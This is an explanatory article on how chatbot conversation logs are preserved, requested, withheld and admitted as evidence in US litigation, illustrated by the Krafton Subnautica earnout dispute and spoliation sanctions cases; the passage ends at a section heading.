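# Chatbot conversation logs as evidence in litigation and corporate disputes

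## What chatbot logs are and how they reach a court

A chat log is the stored record of a conversation with an AI chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Microsoft Copilot. It holds the user's prompts, the chatbot's answers, any uploaded files, message times and account data. The provider, meaning the company that runs the chatbot, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, usually keeps its own copy. People ask chatbots about contracts, dismissals, investigations and lawsuits, and if the matter ends in a dispute, the other side may ask for the logs. Most of the court decisions on such requests come from the United States in 2025 and 2026. The cases range from criminal fraud to a dispute over a video-game studio, in which chats by the chief executive of Krafton, a game publisher, served as evidence of motive.

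### What a log contains

K&L Gates' *Litigation Minute* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, sorts chatbot records into prompts, outputs and activity logs, meaning data about when and how someone used the tool. According to OpenAI's *Exporting data from a ChatGPT Edu workspace*, the file that a ChatGPT user can download can include conversations, the files and other assets used in them, and metadata about the account and the conversations, such as account names and dates. The dates may matter a great deal in a dispute about a dismissal, because they can show whether the manager asked about severance pay the day before the employee complained or the day after.

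Among older kinds of record, email is the closest to a chatbot log, but people write emails for a reader and usually know that the reader may keep or forward them. A search history is more candid but much less detailed. It may show that someone looked up "wrongful dismissal", and when, but not why. A private note can give reasons, but only those the writer chose to record, and nobody replies to it. A chatbot user explains the situation to get a useful reply, reads the reply, objects, adds a fact left out the first time and asks again. The log keeps that sequence, so a stranger can later follow how the user's thinking changed over an hour.

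A teenager identified in court papers as R.K.C. sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube in 2023 over social media addiction and harm to his mental health. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) reports that he typed a remark of his father's about a million-dollar settlement into ChatGPT and asked what his father meant. He probably would not have emailed that question to anyone, and a search engine would have been little help. The defence lawyers obtained the chat. Racovsky's *ChatGPT como testigo* (2026), a report in the Spanish-language outlet Infobae, cites experts who say that chats reveal thought and intention with unprecedented clarity. That seems true of many prompts, but people also ask chatbots hypothetical questions, try out plans they later drop and ask on behalf of friends.

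The chatbot, not the user, writes much of the text in a log. It may use a phrase like "minimise retaliation exposure" when the user never thought in those terms, and a lawyer who quotes the phrase alone can make it look like the user's own. The chatbot's answers are still evidence of what the user had read. If it warned a manager that a dismissal might be unlawful, the manager will find it hard to say that they never thought of the risk. *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application* (Wanniarachchi Kankanamge, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) points out that such tools may give different outputs for the same input, so nobody can recover a lost answer by typing the question in again.

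### Where the copies are

One conversation can leave copies in several places, and a user who deletes one of them may leave the others intact.

The user's own device is the most obvious place to look. Wanniarachchi Kankanamge and colleagues posed as criminals on a single Windows computer and asked ChatGPT for, among other things, a bank email that could be used for phishing. After they removed the application, text of the email was still in the computer's working memory. Traces of the program also stayed in the Windows registry, a database of system settings, even after they switched the computer off. The memory result depended on nobody having restarted the computer, and the team did not test encrypted drives. Registry entries are better evidence that someone had the program than of what they typed into it.

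A language model run offline still leaves records on the user's computer, even though no provider is involved. Murtuza (2026), in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, examined three popular programs for running models this way and recovered prompt histories in plain text. Police often don't need forensic methods to read someone's chats. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* quotes Michael Price, a litigation director at the US association of criminal defence lawyers, who says that most people simply consent when officers ask to look through their phones.

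The account history is the copy that users see when they log in. Users can export it, but according to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, the export may take up to seven days to arrive and the download link expires after 24 hours. OpenAI also warns that an export cannot recover chats the user has already deleted. Screenshots are quicker but weaker as evidence, because they show only the part of the conversation that somebody chose to capture and leave out most of the metadata.

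The provider's standard public terms govern a consumer account, while a contract with an organisation governs a business account and usually limits how the provider may train on the chats or disclose them. Employees on ChatGPT's Business and Enterprise plans cannot export their history from the settings menu, but their employer may have a copy they never see. Microsoft 365 Copilot prompts, for example, are stored in a hidden folder of the user's mailbox, according to *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (davidrobbins, 2026), a post on Microsoft's security blog. Users cannot readily open the folder, but compliance administrators can search it. Microsoft tells organisations to check what they hold with those search tools rather than by looking at the messages still visible in the app.

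The provider also keeps a copy on its servers until the retention period ends. This period, the time a provider or organisation keeps a log before deleting it, varies with the provider and the type of account. Some customers contract for zero data retention, under which the provider does not store prompts and answers after responding. While the provider has a copy, it may act on it. TechSpot describes a Florida case in which OpenAI alerted the FBI to a user who had repeatedly written of plans to harm a former girlfriend. The user later pleaded guilty to stalking and making electronic threats. OpenAI also disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to governments and police in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. Private litigants face a higher barrier. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* argues that the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy statute,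 probably prevents them from using a subpoena, a formal demand for evidence, to get the content of chats from a company like OpenAI.

### The course of a lawsuit

The University of Houston Law Center's *Discovery in Federal Civil Cases* lists the stages of a US civil case as pleading, discovery, summary judgment, trial and appeal. In the pleadings, each side states its claims and defences. A judge can grant summary judgment, which is a ruling without a trial, when no real dispute about the important facts remains.

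Suppose an engineer reports a safety fault, and a month later her manager fires her. She sues the company, claiming that he fired her for the report, while he says it was for poor performance. Two weeks before the firing, he had asked a chatbot, on his work account, how to let her go without trouble.

Once the company expects to be sued, perhaps because the engineer's lawyer has written, it must keep any evidence that may matter, even if no lawsuit has been filed. Its lawyers will normally issue a litigation hold, an instruction to stop deleting such material. If the manager clears his chat history anyway, that is spoliation, the loss or destruction of evidence that a party had a duty to keep. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reprinted in the University of Iowa's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*, sets out the penalties. They apply only if the company failed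 to take reasonable steps to preserve the chats and the lost data cannot be restored or replaced, so they may not apply if there is a second copy in that hidden mailbox folder. If the loss harms the engineer's case, the judge may order measures to cure the harm. The judge may let the jury presume that the chats were unfavourable to the company, or decide the whole case against it, only after finding that the company meant to deprive the engineer of them.

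Discovery is the stage in which each side must hand over relevant material that is not privileged. The engineer's lawyer requests chats, describing them with reasonable particularity, and the company has 30 days to respond. The request covers chats in the company's possession, custody or control. It must also be proportional, which means the judge weighs the stakes and the likely value of the material against the burden and expense of producing it. A request for every prompt any employee typed in three years would probably fail, but the company would find it hard to oppose one for the manager's chats about the engineer in the two months before she lost her job.

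Law firms broadly agree that chats fall under these ordinary rules. Spencer Fane's *Prompts and Production* (2026) classes prompts, outputs and usage logs as electronically stored information, a legal category that also includes emails and spreadsheets. Arnold & Porter's *Courts Are Starting to Define What AI Discovery Means* (2025) advises that it will often be appropriate to object to requests for these records unless they bear directly on the claims or defences, but recommends preserving them anyway. The company can make requests too. Morgan Lewis' *Evolving Discovery Strategies for the AI Era* (2026) observes that plaintiffs use chatbots to prepare declarations and calculate damages, and the engineer may have used one for both.

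Some of the material exchanged in discovery will be sensitive. Either side can ask for a protective order, a court order that limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. The engineer might want one for chats that mention her health. When a request includes the conversations of people unconnected to the case, the court may also require de-identification, the removal of names and other direct identifiers from the records.

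A party that wants to withhold a relevant chat as privileged must say so and describe the chat well enough for the other side to assess the claim. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between client and lawyer made to get or give legal advice. The manager's email to the company's lawyer about the dismissal would probably qualify. His chat has a weaker claim because the chatbot is not a lawyer. This was one obstacle to privilege for Bradley Heppner, a financial executive charged with fraud, who consulted the consumer version of Claude after receiving a grand jury subpoena. The *AI Emerging Tech Brief* (2026) from NAAG, the association of US state attorneys general, discusses his case alongside a federal ruling that reached the opposite result.

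Work-product protection covers material that a party or its representative prepares in anticipation of litigation, such as the outline of her claim that the engineer wrote with a chatbot's help. An opponent can overcome this protection by showing that it has a substantial need for the material and cannot get the equivalent without undue hardship. Even then, the court must protect the mental impressions and legal theories of the party's lawyer or other representative from disclosure.

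Both protections can be waived, or lost, usually by disclosing the material to an outsider. For attorney-client privilege, showing the communication to almost any outsider may be enough. Work product protection is harder to waive. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Impact of Using GenAI on Maintaining Privilege* (2026) describes a court that found no waiver when a litigant without a lawyer used ChatGPT. The court reasoned that waiver required disclosure to an adversary, or in a way likely to reach one, and that AI programs are "tools, not persons".

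Admission comes later, when a party offers the chat as evidence and the judge decides whether the court may consider it. Federal judges decide this under the *Federal Rules of Evidence*. The chat must be relevant, meaning that it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less likely. The party offering it must also authenticate it by showing that it is what they say it is. Account data might authenticate the manager's chat, or he might admit under questioning that he typed it.

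The other common objection is hearsay, a person's statement made outside the hearing and offered to prove that what it says is true. The federal rules exempt statements by an opposing party's employee about matters within the job, so the engineer can generally use the manager's prompts against the company. No person made the chatbot's answers, so any argument over them is more likely to be about whether they are reliable.

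The jury must still decide the evidence's weight, or how much it proves. The manager may testify that he wanted to be fair and was checking the law. Jurors can believe him, or they can doubt him because he never mentioned her performance to the chatbot.

### Obtaining a log, withholding it and admitting it

A chat log raises three separate questions: whether an opponent can obtain it, whether it is privileged and whether a court will admit it. The answers often differ, but headlines that call chats "not protected" don't distinguish between them. Under Rule 26(b)(1), information "need not be admissible in evidence to be discoverable", as Chambers' *Litigation 2026*, a guide for lawyers, also notes. The engineer may therefore be allowed to read a chat in which the manager complains about another employee, but not to show it to the jury.

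Anyone who wants a chat that isn't privileged still needs a lawful way to get it, and the way depends on which copy they want. Even if the Stored Communications Act stops OpenAI from answering a civil subpoena, it does not protect a user who can download the same conversation from a direct request by an opponent.

Privilege is the hardest of the three to separate from the others, because it partly limits discovery. Rule 26 covers only "nonprivileged matter", so a valid claim of privilege keeps a chat from the other side. But privilege can still apply after the other side has the chat. If the company hands over a privileged chat by mistake, it can notify the engineer's lawyer, who must then return, set aside or destroy it and may not use it until the court has ruled. In a criminal case, the court may consider privilege only once the government already has the material, as it did after federal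 agents seized devices containing Heppner's AI-generated documents from his home.

### How often chats turn up in court

Nobody has a full count. The best-known figure comes from The Washington Post, which reported on August 27, 2026 that it had found chatbot logs cited in 12 US court cases over the previous two years. Its reporters reviewed public records and local news stories, according to passages quoted on Slashdot. The twelve include civil cases, such as R.K.C.'s suit against the social media companies, and criminal ones, such as the Florida threats case and Heppner's fraud prosecution. Prosecutors seem to value chats for much the same reason that civil lawyers do. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and cybersecurity expert, told ABC 17 News that suspects expect confidentiality and so ask "very straightforward, very direct questions".

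Twelve is a minimum, because neither the police nor the parties to a civil case have to present in court all the evidence they obtain. The method probably misses more civil cases than criminal ones. An arrest tends to produce a public affidavit and a story in the local paper. Companies exchange discovery material privately, often under a protective order, and many settle before either side has filed the relevant parts. R.K.C.'s case ended in July 2026 with three settlements and the claim against Meta dropped, and one of his lawyers said the ChatGPT messages had made no difference to the outcome. If the parties had settled a few months sooner, the messages might never have become public.

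## The Krafton case: a chief executive's chats as evidence of motive

The dispute over Krafton's video-game studio left a fuller public record than R.K.C.'s case. It went to trial in November 2025 in the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears business disputes without a jury, so Vice Chancellor Will weighed the evidence herself. Her opinion the following March, *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (2026), described how the company's chief executive had used ChatGPT and what the company did next.

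Krafton, a South Korean publisher best known for *PUBG: Battlegrounds*, bought Unknown Worlds, the maker of the game *Subnautica*, in 2021. In July 2025 it fired the studio's three leaders, who were weeks away from releasing a sequel. Fortis Advisors, representing the studio's former shareholders, sued for breach of contract and won the first phase of the case. The chats are strong evidence that the chief executive wanted to avoid a large payment. But Krafton would probably have lost without them, because the ruling rests mainly on what the contract allowed the company to do.

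### The deal and the forecast

Krafton paid $500 million upfront and promised an earnout, a deferred payment of up to $250 million that depended on the studio's revenue. Krafton would owe $3.12 for each dollar of revenue above $69.8 million in the studio's best four consecutive quarters, so it would reach the $250 million cap at revenue of about $150 million. Only revenue up to December 31, 2025 counted, although the sellers could extend the period by six months.

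A buyer with such a contract can save money by holding a game back until the period ends. The sellers had negotiated some protection against this. The purchase agreement left "operational control" of the studio, including the decision on when to launch a game, with its founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and with Ted Gill, who ran the business side and later became its chief executive. They kept that control as long as any one of them still worked there, and Krafton could fire them only for "Cause", which the contract defined narrowly. If one of them left voluntarily, the revenue that counted towards the earnout would fall by just $1 million.

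By May 2025 the studio was preparing to release *Subnautica 2* on August 14 in early access, meaning that players would buy the unfinished game and the developers would use players' feedback to improve it. Krafton's finance team calculated that selling more than 1.67 million copies by the fourth quarter would trigger the earnout. The team estimated the payment at $191.8 million in its base case and $242.2 million in its best case. Another internal analysis valued the studio at only about $93.5 million.

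Changhan Kim, Krafton's chief executive, had personally led the acquisition. On May 20 he told Cleveland that the payment could significantly reduce the studio's book value and that he would have to answer for this, and he asked whether there was any need to rush the release. He complained to Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, that the contract was a bad deal and that he did not want to be a "pushover". Park thought the game was in reasonable shape and pointed out that this could become an issue if the matter went to court.

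Kim began to consider firing the three leaders. On June 2 Park warned him over Slack that dismissing them for cause would very likely not free Krafton from the earnout if the game sold well. She wrote that the company would gain little beyond punishing them and might face a lawsuit and damage to its reputation. Some press accounts, including 楊's *不想發2.5億獎金 遊戲執行長聽ChatGPT裁員...奪權大戰落幕* (2026), attribute this warning to Krafton's legal department, but the message quoted in the court's opinion is Park's.

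### ChatGPT's advice and Krafton's actions

Kim then asked ChatGPT, which gave him much the same answer. He wrote to Park, "Now, chatgpt starts to answer that it is difficult to cancel the ..." and complained that under this contract Krafton could "only be dragged around". He asked her to contact the legal department and call him. Moments later she sent him the clause on operational control.

At ChatGPT's suggestion, Kim set up an internal task force, Project X, to negotiate a deal on the earnout or carry out a "Take Over" of the studio. He also asked the chatbot what Krafton should do if the two sides failed to agree. It produced a "Response Strategy to a 'No-Deal' Scenario", which Kim shared with Richard Yoon, Krafton's head of strategy and operations. Will found that Krafton followed most of the recommendations over the next month. The table compares these recommendations with the company's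 actions in June 2025.

| Date | ChatGPT's suggestion | What Krafton did |
|---|---|---|
| Early June | Form a task force | Kim set up Project X. |
| June 6 to 10 | Prepare legal defence materials, including memos on the contract and a log of communications | The legal department drafted a letter and sent it to the founders on June 10. It told them to take back their old titles and lead work on the sequel. Krafton also began collecting evidence of Cleveland's film work. |
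| June 12 | Frame the dispute early as one about quality and the trust of fans | Krafton posted a message on the studio's websites saying that it had asked the founders to return to the game. It added, falsely, that they were considering the offer. |
| By late June | Lock down publishing rights on Steam, the main online shop for PC games, and on consoles, as well as access to the code | Krafton took control of the game's publishing on Steam, so the studio could not release it. Gill asked repeatedly for control back. |

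The strategy also included retention packages for important staff and a mix of hard and soft tactics to encourage moderates at the studio to compromise. Will did not link either to a specific act.

Krafton's actions closely match ChatGPT's advice, but this does not prove that every idea came from the chatbot. On June 4, Yoon circulated a plan with a draft announcement telling fans that the game would be late and suggesting that the founders had not been involved in it. The opinion gives no date for the "No-Deal" strategy and introduces it after describing the events of June 5. Krafton may therefore have planned its appeal to the fans before ChatGPT recommended one, although Kim suggested having the chatbot draft the message. The dismissals are even less likely to have been ChatGPT's idea, because Kim was considering them before Park's warning and the advice quoted in the opinion does not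 recommend them.

After losing access to Steam, the studio had little choice but to negotiate. Gill discussed a settlement in which the three leaders would leave and accept an agreed amount for the earnout, but the talks stalled. On June 27 Yoon told Kim that it "might actually be easier to just do a takeover", and Kim replied, "Set a date." Krafton sent the termination letters on July 1, giving as its only reason that the three intended to release the game prematurely. On the same day it replaced them on the studio's board, and the new board resolved that nobody could release the game without board approval.

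### The deleted chats

At trial Kim admitted that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs, including the conversation in which the chatbot told him the earnout would be difficult to cancel. The court knew about that answer because Kim had repeated it to Park on Slack and because the lawyers questioned him about it. The court also had the "No-Deal" strategy as an exhibit, from the copy Kim had shared with Yoon in company messages.

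Those messages preserve what ChatGPT told Kim, or his summary of it, but not what he typed, which the log would show. Kim might have asked neutrally about Krafton's options if the talks failed, or he might have asked for a way to avoid paying whatever the contract required. A court trying to establish his motive would want to know which. Will quoted none of his prompts but wrote that Kim had consulted the chatbot "to contrive" a takeover strategy. That is a reasonable reading of the surrounding evidence, especially since Kim was so blunt with Park.

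Will mentioned the deletion only in a footnote. She did not penalise Krafton for it or presume that the missing chats were unfavourable. She also did not say when Kim had deleted them, which would matter to any spoliation argument. Park had raised the risk of a lawsuit in writing before Kim opened the chat in question, so Krafton would have found it awkward to argue that nobody anticipated litigation.

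### The contract findings

Will had split the case into two phases. She expedited the claims about the dismissals and control of the studio, because money might not make up for losing control of a unique game, and left the earnout and damages for the second phase. The main question in the first phase was therefore whether the contract allowed Krafton's actions, and Kim's reasons for them were secondary.

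To justify the dismissals, Krafton had to prove Cause. By the time of the trial, it had dropped the argument in its termination letters that the game was not ready. Instead, it argued that Cleveland and McGuire had secretly given up their jobs while Gill covered for them, and that all three had copied confidential data. The only part of the definition still in dispute was an "intentional act of dishonesty". Krafton contended that any deliberate act was enough, whatever its purpose. Will disagreed, reasoning that people can breach a contract without meaning to, but that dishonesty requires a deceptive state of mind. Krafton therefore had to show that the leaders had consciously set out to deceive it.

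The founders had indeed stepped back. Cleveland burned out after an earlier game, *Moonbreaker*, failed, and by 2024 he was working about four hours a week, mostly on a *Subnautica* film. McGuire had moved from managing programmers to working on projects about the social effects of games. But Krafton knew this, and Will found no deception. Gill had discussed the founders' new titles with Park in July 2024, and Krafton's finance staff had processed pay cuts that took each founder from nearly $400,000 a year to $100,000.

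The "mend the hold" doctrine was another obstacle to Krafton's role-change argument. Under it, a party to a contract generally cannot give one reason for its conduct and switch to another when the first fails in court. Krafton had admitted in written answers that it discovered the grounds for the argument in May and June 2025, so it could have relied on them in the July letters but chose not to.

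Krafton had a stronger argument about the downloads. McGuire had copied 99,902 files and Cleveland 72,140. Gill had exported data including his email and Slack messages, and when an operations manager asked about it, he said he was "just backing a few things up". Will called the downloads wrong and rejected the claim that the three had an absolute right to the data. But she accepted that they feared Krafton was about to lock them out, and found that they had kept the material confidential and later returned it. She concluded that they had broken the rules to protect the studio's work, and that this was not an intentional act of dishonesty.

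Krafton also argued that, even if it had no Cause to fire the three, they had forfeited operational control because they had stopped running the studio in the ordinary course of business, made staffing changes that needed its consent and acted in bad faith. Will judged the ordinary course by how the studio as a whole operated, and the founders had already let others lead an earlier *Subnautica* game. The developers promoted to lead the sequel were not company executives, so their appointments did not need Krafton's approval. As for bad faith, the contract did not require the founders to keep their old jobs, and they had been open about leaving them.

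### Whether the chats changed the result

None of those findings depends on what Kim typed into ChatGPT. In the legal analysis, Will named the chatbot only in two footnotes, both to a passage about the downloads, which Krafton discovered after the dismissals. An employer can justify a dismissal with misconduct it discovers later, but it must show that the misconduct met the contract's standard for dismissal and that it would have fired the person for it. The second requirement made Krafton's motive relevant. Will did not believe Krafton's executives when they said they would have fired the leaders of a $500 million acquisition over a data backup and an evasive remark. She found that Krafton had wanted to avoid the earnout and "went searching for a pretext".

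By then Krafton's defence had failed to meet the first requirement, because the downloads were not intentionally dishonest. The finding of pretext was an additional reason to reject the defence, so the outcome would very likely have been the same without the chats.

Will could probably have found the same motive, too. The trial record contained 1,538 joint exhibits, and much of the most damaging material had nothing to do with a chatbot:

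- The finance team's forecasts put a figure on what Krafton stood to pay, and Kim confirmed that he had seen them.
- Notes of the May 20 meeting recorded him worrying about the earnout and questioning the need for a quick release.
- His Slack messages to Park described the deal as a humiliation, and her reply of June 2 told him that firing the leaders would probably not cancel the payment.
- Thiago Oliveira, whom Krafton had assigned to support the studio, told a colleague he was starting to think people wanted "excuses to not pay the earn outs".
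- Krafton's creative director had favoured an early access release within the year, which undercut the claim that the game was not ready.
- Krafton changed its explanation for the dismissals after Fortis sued.

Unlike these records, the "No-Deal" strategy puts a letter from the legal department, a message to fans and a change of access rights on Steam into one plan for a dispute over the earnout. Taken separately, each of these actions might look like a parent company's clumsy response to a game it thought unfinished. A document like this would prove little by itself, since executives receive many proposals they never adopt and a chatbot can produce one in seconds. It became persuasive because Kim passed it to the person running strategy and the company then did most of what it recommended.

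The chats may also have affected how Will read the other evidence. The chatbot appears on the first page of her opinion, well before the definition of Cause, and the case depended partly on which witnesses she believed. Nobody can measure that effect. Even without the chats, she would still have had executives whose story had changed since July and messages in which they discussed a takeover.

The chats could have mattered much more in the second phase. In the purchase agreement, Krafton had also promised not to take actions whose primary business purpose was to deprive the sellers of the earnout. Will did not decide whether it had broken that promise. To win that claim, Fortis would have had to prove Kim's purpose, and the missing prompts could have helped either side. If Kim had asked how to protect an unfinished game from a bad launch, for example, the prompt would have helped Krafton.

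The case is an example of how a judge may use chats once they are in evidence. Will did not rule on whether Kim's conversations were privileged or on any objection to admitting them, so the opinion is of little help to a party still fighting to obtain someone else's logs.

### The remedy and the settlement

Will ordered Krafton to reinstate Gill as the studio's chief executive, with control over the early access release, and to restore his access to Steam. The contract provided for such orders, known as specific performance, and Krafton gave no persuasive reason to depart from it. Will did not reinstate Cleveland and McGuire, because they had already left daily operations to Gill, and under the contract the three kept control as long as one of them was employed. She also refused to return them to the board, since Krafton, as sole owner, was entitled to choose the directors. But she barred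 Krafton from using the board to obstruct Gill's decision on the launch.

The original deadline for earning the payment had passed on December 31, 2025, and restoring Gill would have been worth much less without an extension. Will therefore added 258 days, the time from the termination letters on July 1, 2025 to her decision on March 16, 2026. The new deadline was September 15, 2026, and the sellers kept their option to extend it by six months, to March 15, 2027. She did not order Krafton to pay the earnout, although 楊 reports that she did. The second phase was to decide whether Krafton owed the earnout and whether it also owed damages for sales lost through the delay.

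*Subnautica 2 Devs Are Getting Higher Bonuses Than They Were Contractually Obligated* (Parreno, 2026) reported that Gill and Krafton continued to fight over the early access launch after the ruling. The game came out on May 15, 2026. It sold four million copies in five days, according to *크래프톤, '서브노티카' 언노운월즈 전 경영진과 합의* (문, 2026) on the Korean news site inews24. That was more than twice the number in the forecast that had alarmed Kim a year earlier. By the end of the month, *KRAFTON to Pay Up to $250 Million to Subnautica 2 Developers* (Таран, 2026) cited a Korean newspaper report that Krafton had agreed to pay the former shareholders up to the full amount.

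On July 1, Krafton disclosed that the Delaware suit had been withdrawn after a settlement, but according to 문, the company did not reveal the terms. The damages phase therefore ended without a ruling on whether Krafton had acted mainly to defeat the earnout. Accounts of the settlement mention no appeal against the March decision.

Zwiezen (2026), citing a Bloomberg report, writes in *The Big Subnautica 2 Legal Drama Has Finally Been Settled* that all of the studio's current employees will receive bonuses in three annual instalments. Previously, only those who worked there when Krafton bought the studio in 2021 were due to get them. Gill, whom the court had put back in charge less than four months before, agreed to step down, and the two companies began looking for an outsider to replace him.

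Krafton reported an operating profit of 410.9 billion won but a net loss of 29.9 billion won for the second quarter of 2026, according to 문 (2026), in *크래프톤, 2분기 영업익 4109억원…전년比 67%↑*. 문 (2026), in *[종합] 크래프톤, 상반기 역대 최대 실적 …'PUBG·서브노티카2' 쌍끌이*, attributes the loss partly to the earnout.

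## Preserving chats and requesting them from the other side

Krafton received no recorded penalty for its chief executive's deleted chats, but courts have penalized other parties severely for lost messages. Sidley's *April's Notable Cases and Events in E-Discovery* (2024) describes a federal appeals court decision upholding the dismissal of a plaintiff's case because she had deleted texts and coordinated with witnesses to delete theirs. Few judges have yet ruled on deleted chatbot logs, so lawyers work mostly from decisions about texts and disappearing messages. The engineer in the earlier example, whose manager consulted a chatbot before firing her, would have to rely on those decisions too.

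### When the duty begins

The duty to preserve can begin before a party expects a lawsuit, if it reasonably should have expected one. In November 2023, shareholders of World Wrestling Entertainment (WWE) sued over the company's merger. They alleged that its controlling stockholder, Vince McMahon, had steered the sale to a friend who offered him a senior role and help with a federal investigation into alleged sexual misconduct. WWE had sent its executives a litigation hold about the sale in January 2023. But in *In re World Wrestling Entertainment, Inc. Merger Litigation* (Laster, 2026), the Delaware Court of Chancery found that the duty had begun by August 31, 2022. McMahon had already discussed a deal with the friend by then, and sophisticated parties know that mergers attract lawsuits.

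People's own messages sometimes establish when their duty to preserve evidence began. In *SA&H Alabama Holdings, LLC v. Last Minute Investments B Inc* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware considered the case of Jason Gerstman, who had sold his heating and air-conditioning businesses and later deleted texts with a former employee. Gerstman pointed out that he was not in litigation with the buyers when he deleted the texts in early 2024. But the buyers had sent demand letters to people around him in October 2023, and he had discussed the risk of a lawsuit in his messages that month. The court held that he could reasonably have foreseen his duty from then on. A chatbot prompt could have the same effect, because a manager who asks whether an employee can sue creates a dated record that he thought she might.

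The duty to preserve evidence also applies to plaintiffs. In *Fast v. GoDaddy.com LLC* (2022), GoDaddy asked the federal district court in Arizona to sanction a former employee who had sued it for discrimination, alleging that she had deleted information from her own devices and accounts. If the engineer has asked a chatbot about her dismissal, she should keep those chats too, though judges make some allowance for individuals who have never been in a lawsuit.

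### Finding and saving the chats

The company's first step is usually to send a hold notice to everyone involved in the dispute. Van Ness Feldman's *AI in the Courtroom and the Boardroom* (2026) warns that standard notices predate chatbots and recommends naming chat histories, relevant prompts and responses, and any AI-written analysis that decision-makers shared or acted on. A notice that asks for "all electronic documents" legally covers chats, but the manager may read it and save his emails without thinking of ChatGPT.

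Someone has to ask employees about the messages they hold. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Infab v. Cusick* (2025), a witness admitted deleting texts about an investigation and testified that the lawyers had never asked him to check his phone. Another resigned after the litigation hold, and the company didn't copy his devices before he left. According to the American Inns of Court's *A Cautionary Tale About Deleting Text Messages*, the company could not rely on employees' assurances or its texting policy to show that it had taken reasonable steps.

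The company's lawyers should ask the manager which chatbots he used, from which accounts and devices, and whether he has deleted anything. They should ask the same questions of anyone who helped him with the dismissal, such as someone in human resources. The administrator of the company's chatbot accounts can then confirm which accounts exist and how long the system keeps their contents. If an employee is about to leave, the company should save that person's chats before closing the account.

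Turning off automatic deletion is more urgent than wording the notice, because each day it stays on can erase another day of messages. Sidley also reports an Ohio case in which a man named Lockridge made no effort to save his texts until February 3, 2022. By his account, he then discovered that his phone was deleting anything older than 30 days, so he had nothing from before January 4.

A company can lose chat logs even after its lawyers order a hold if the person carrying it out doesn't check how long the system keeps them. The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, has an internal chatbot tool called ChatExplorer. *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025) recounts the Times's explanation for losing some of the tool's logs. Its in-house lawyers ordered a hold, but the employee responsible for carrying it out believed that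 the system already kept the logs for a year, when it kept them for only 90 days. OpenAI said about five months of chats were missing. The Times later moved the logs to a system that keeps them for 360 days and made a second copy to be kept for ten years.

The next step is to request an export, which on many business accounts only an administrator can do. The export can take a week, so it is best to request it on the first day. The original conversations should stay in the account afterwards, in case the other side questions the copy. Screenshots are useful while waiting for the file but cannot replace it, because they may show the chatbot's advice without the question that prompted it.

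Finally, the company should record who searched each account and on what date, which settings they found and changed, what period the export covers and where the file is. A technician can also record the file's hash, a string of characters calculated from its contents that will no longer match if anyone alters the file. Arnold & Porter recommends documented, proportionate preservation rather than capturing all AI activity in the organisation. For example, if one manager asked a chatbot about a dismissal, the company does not need to save every employee's unrelated chats.

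### Personal accounts used for work

The company clearly has "possession, custody, or control" of the accounts it pays for and administers. But the manager may have used his own ChatGPT account, perhaps because the company had not bought one or because he did not want colleagues to see the conversation.

Federal courts disagree about what control means. Some require the company to have a legal right to obtain the material, and under that test a clause in the manager's contract about work records might settle the question. Others, including courts in New York, also find control where the company has the practical ability to get the material. A manager who made the disputed decision and still works there will usually cooperate if his employer asks, but a former employee may not.

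Judge Wang has ruled on a similar problem in the copyright litigation. According to SDNY Blog, she ordered the production of direct messages that OpenAI and Microsoft employees had sent on X, despite a state law that restricts employers' access to their employees' social media. Her order did not concern chatbots, but it makes it harder for an employer to argue that an account is exempt from discovery just because it belongs to an employee.

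The least intrusive option is for the manager to export his own account and give the relevant conversations to the company's lawyers, so that the company itself never sees the rest. If he refuses, the company should record its request and his answer, and tell the engineer's lawyer, who can then subpoena him directly.

### What Rule 37(e) requires

If a chat has been lost, a federal court first asks whether the party had a duty to preserve it at the time. It then asks whether the party took reasonable, though not necessarily perfect, steps to preserve it, and whether another copy exists. Even an email quoting the chat to a colleague may be enough of a copy to end the inquiry.

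The lost material must also be relevant to the case. OpenAI wanted to question a witness from the Times for four hours about the missing ChatExplorer logs. Wang refused because the logs were irrelevant to the lawsuit, so the rule did not apply to their accidental loss.

If those conditions hold, the available sanctions depend on prejudice and intent. Prejudice means harm to the other side's ability to prove its case, and the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary" to cure it, such as making the company pay for a forensic search or letting the engineer tell the jury about the deletion. Harsher sanctions, such as presuming that the chat was unfavourable, require intent to deprive the other side of the evidence, so even gross carelessness does not justify them.

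Gerstman's conduct met the test of intent more clearly than most. His lawyers, whom he had apparently misled, told the buyers that he had withheld nothing. But the buyers noticed that his phone records showed "likes" on messages missing from the thread. He eventually admitted deleting texts, and his own forensic expert could not determine how many were deleted or when. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware found bad faith by clear and convincing evidence. It did not find spoliation for gaps in his call records, because the buyers had not shown that he had suppressed them. A gap in an export is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove deletion.

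The most direct ruling on a deleted chatbot history is *Miller v. Regions Bank* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama. H. Gregory Harp, a lawyer in the case, had filed a brief containing four invented quotations. On April 20, 2026, the judge ordered him to produce screenshots of every ChatGPT conversation about the case. Three days later, Harp deleted his account and obtained a $5.27 refund for the unused part of his subscription, which ended his access at once. He then told the judge that he had tried in good faith to recover the account. The judge inferred that the history would have shown ChatGPT inventing the quotations. Other consequences included disqualification from the case and a six-month suspension from practice, according to eDiscovery Today's *Career-Altering Sanctions Imposed on Counsel for Deleting ChatGPT Account* (2026).

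*Miller* is a weaker precedent for ordinary disputes than those penalties might suggest. Harp had defied a direct order, which most people who clear their chat history will not have received. He had also deprived the court, rather than an opposing party, of evidence. The judge doubted that Rule 37(e) covered this and relied on the court's inherent power to punish bad faith, but added that the inference would be proper under the rule too.

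### Delaware's lower threshold

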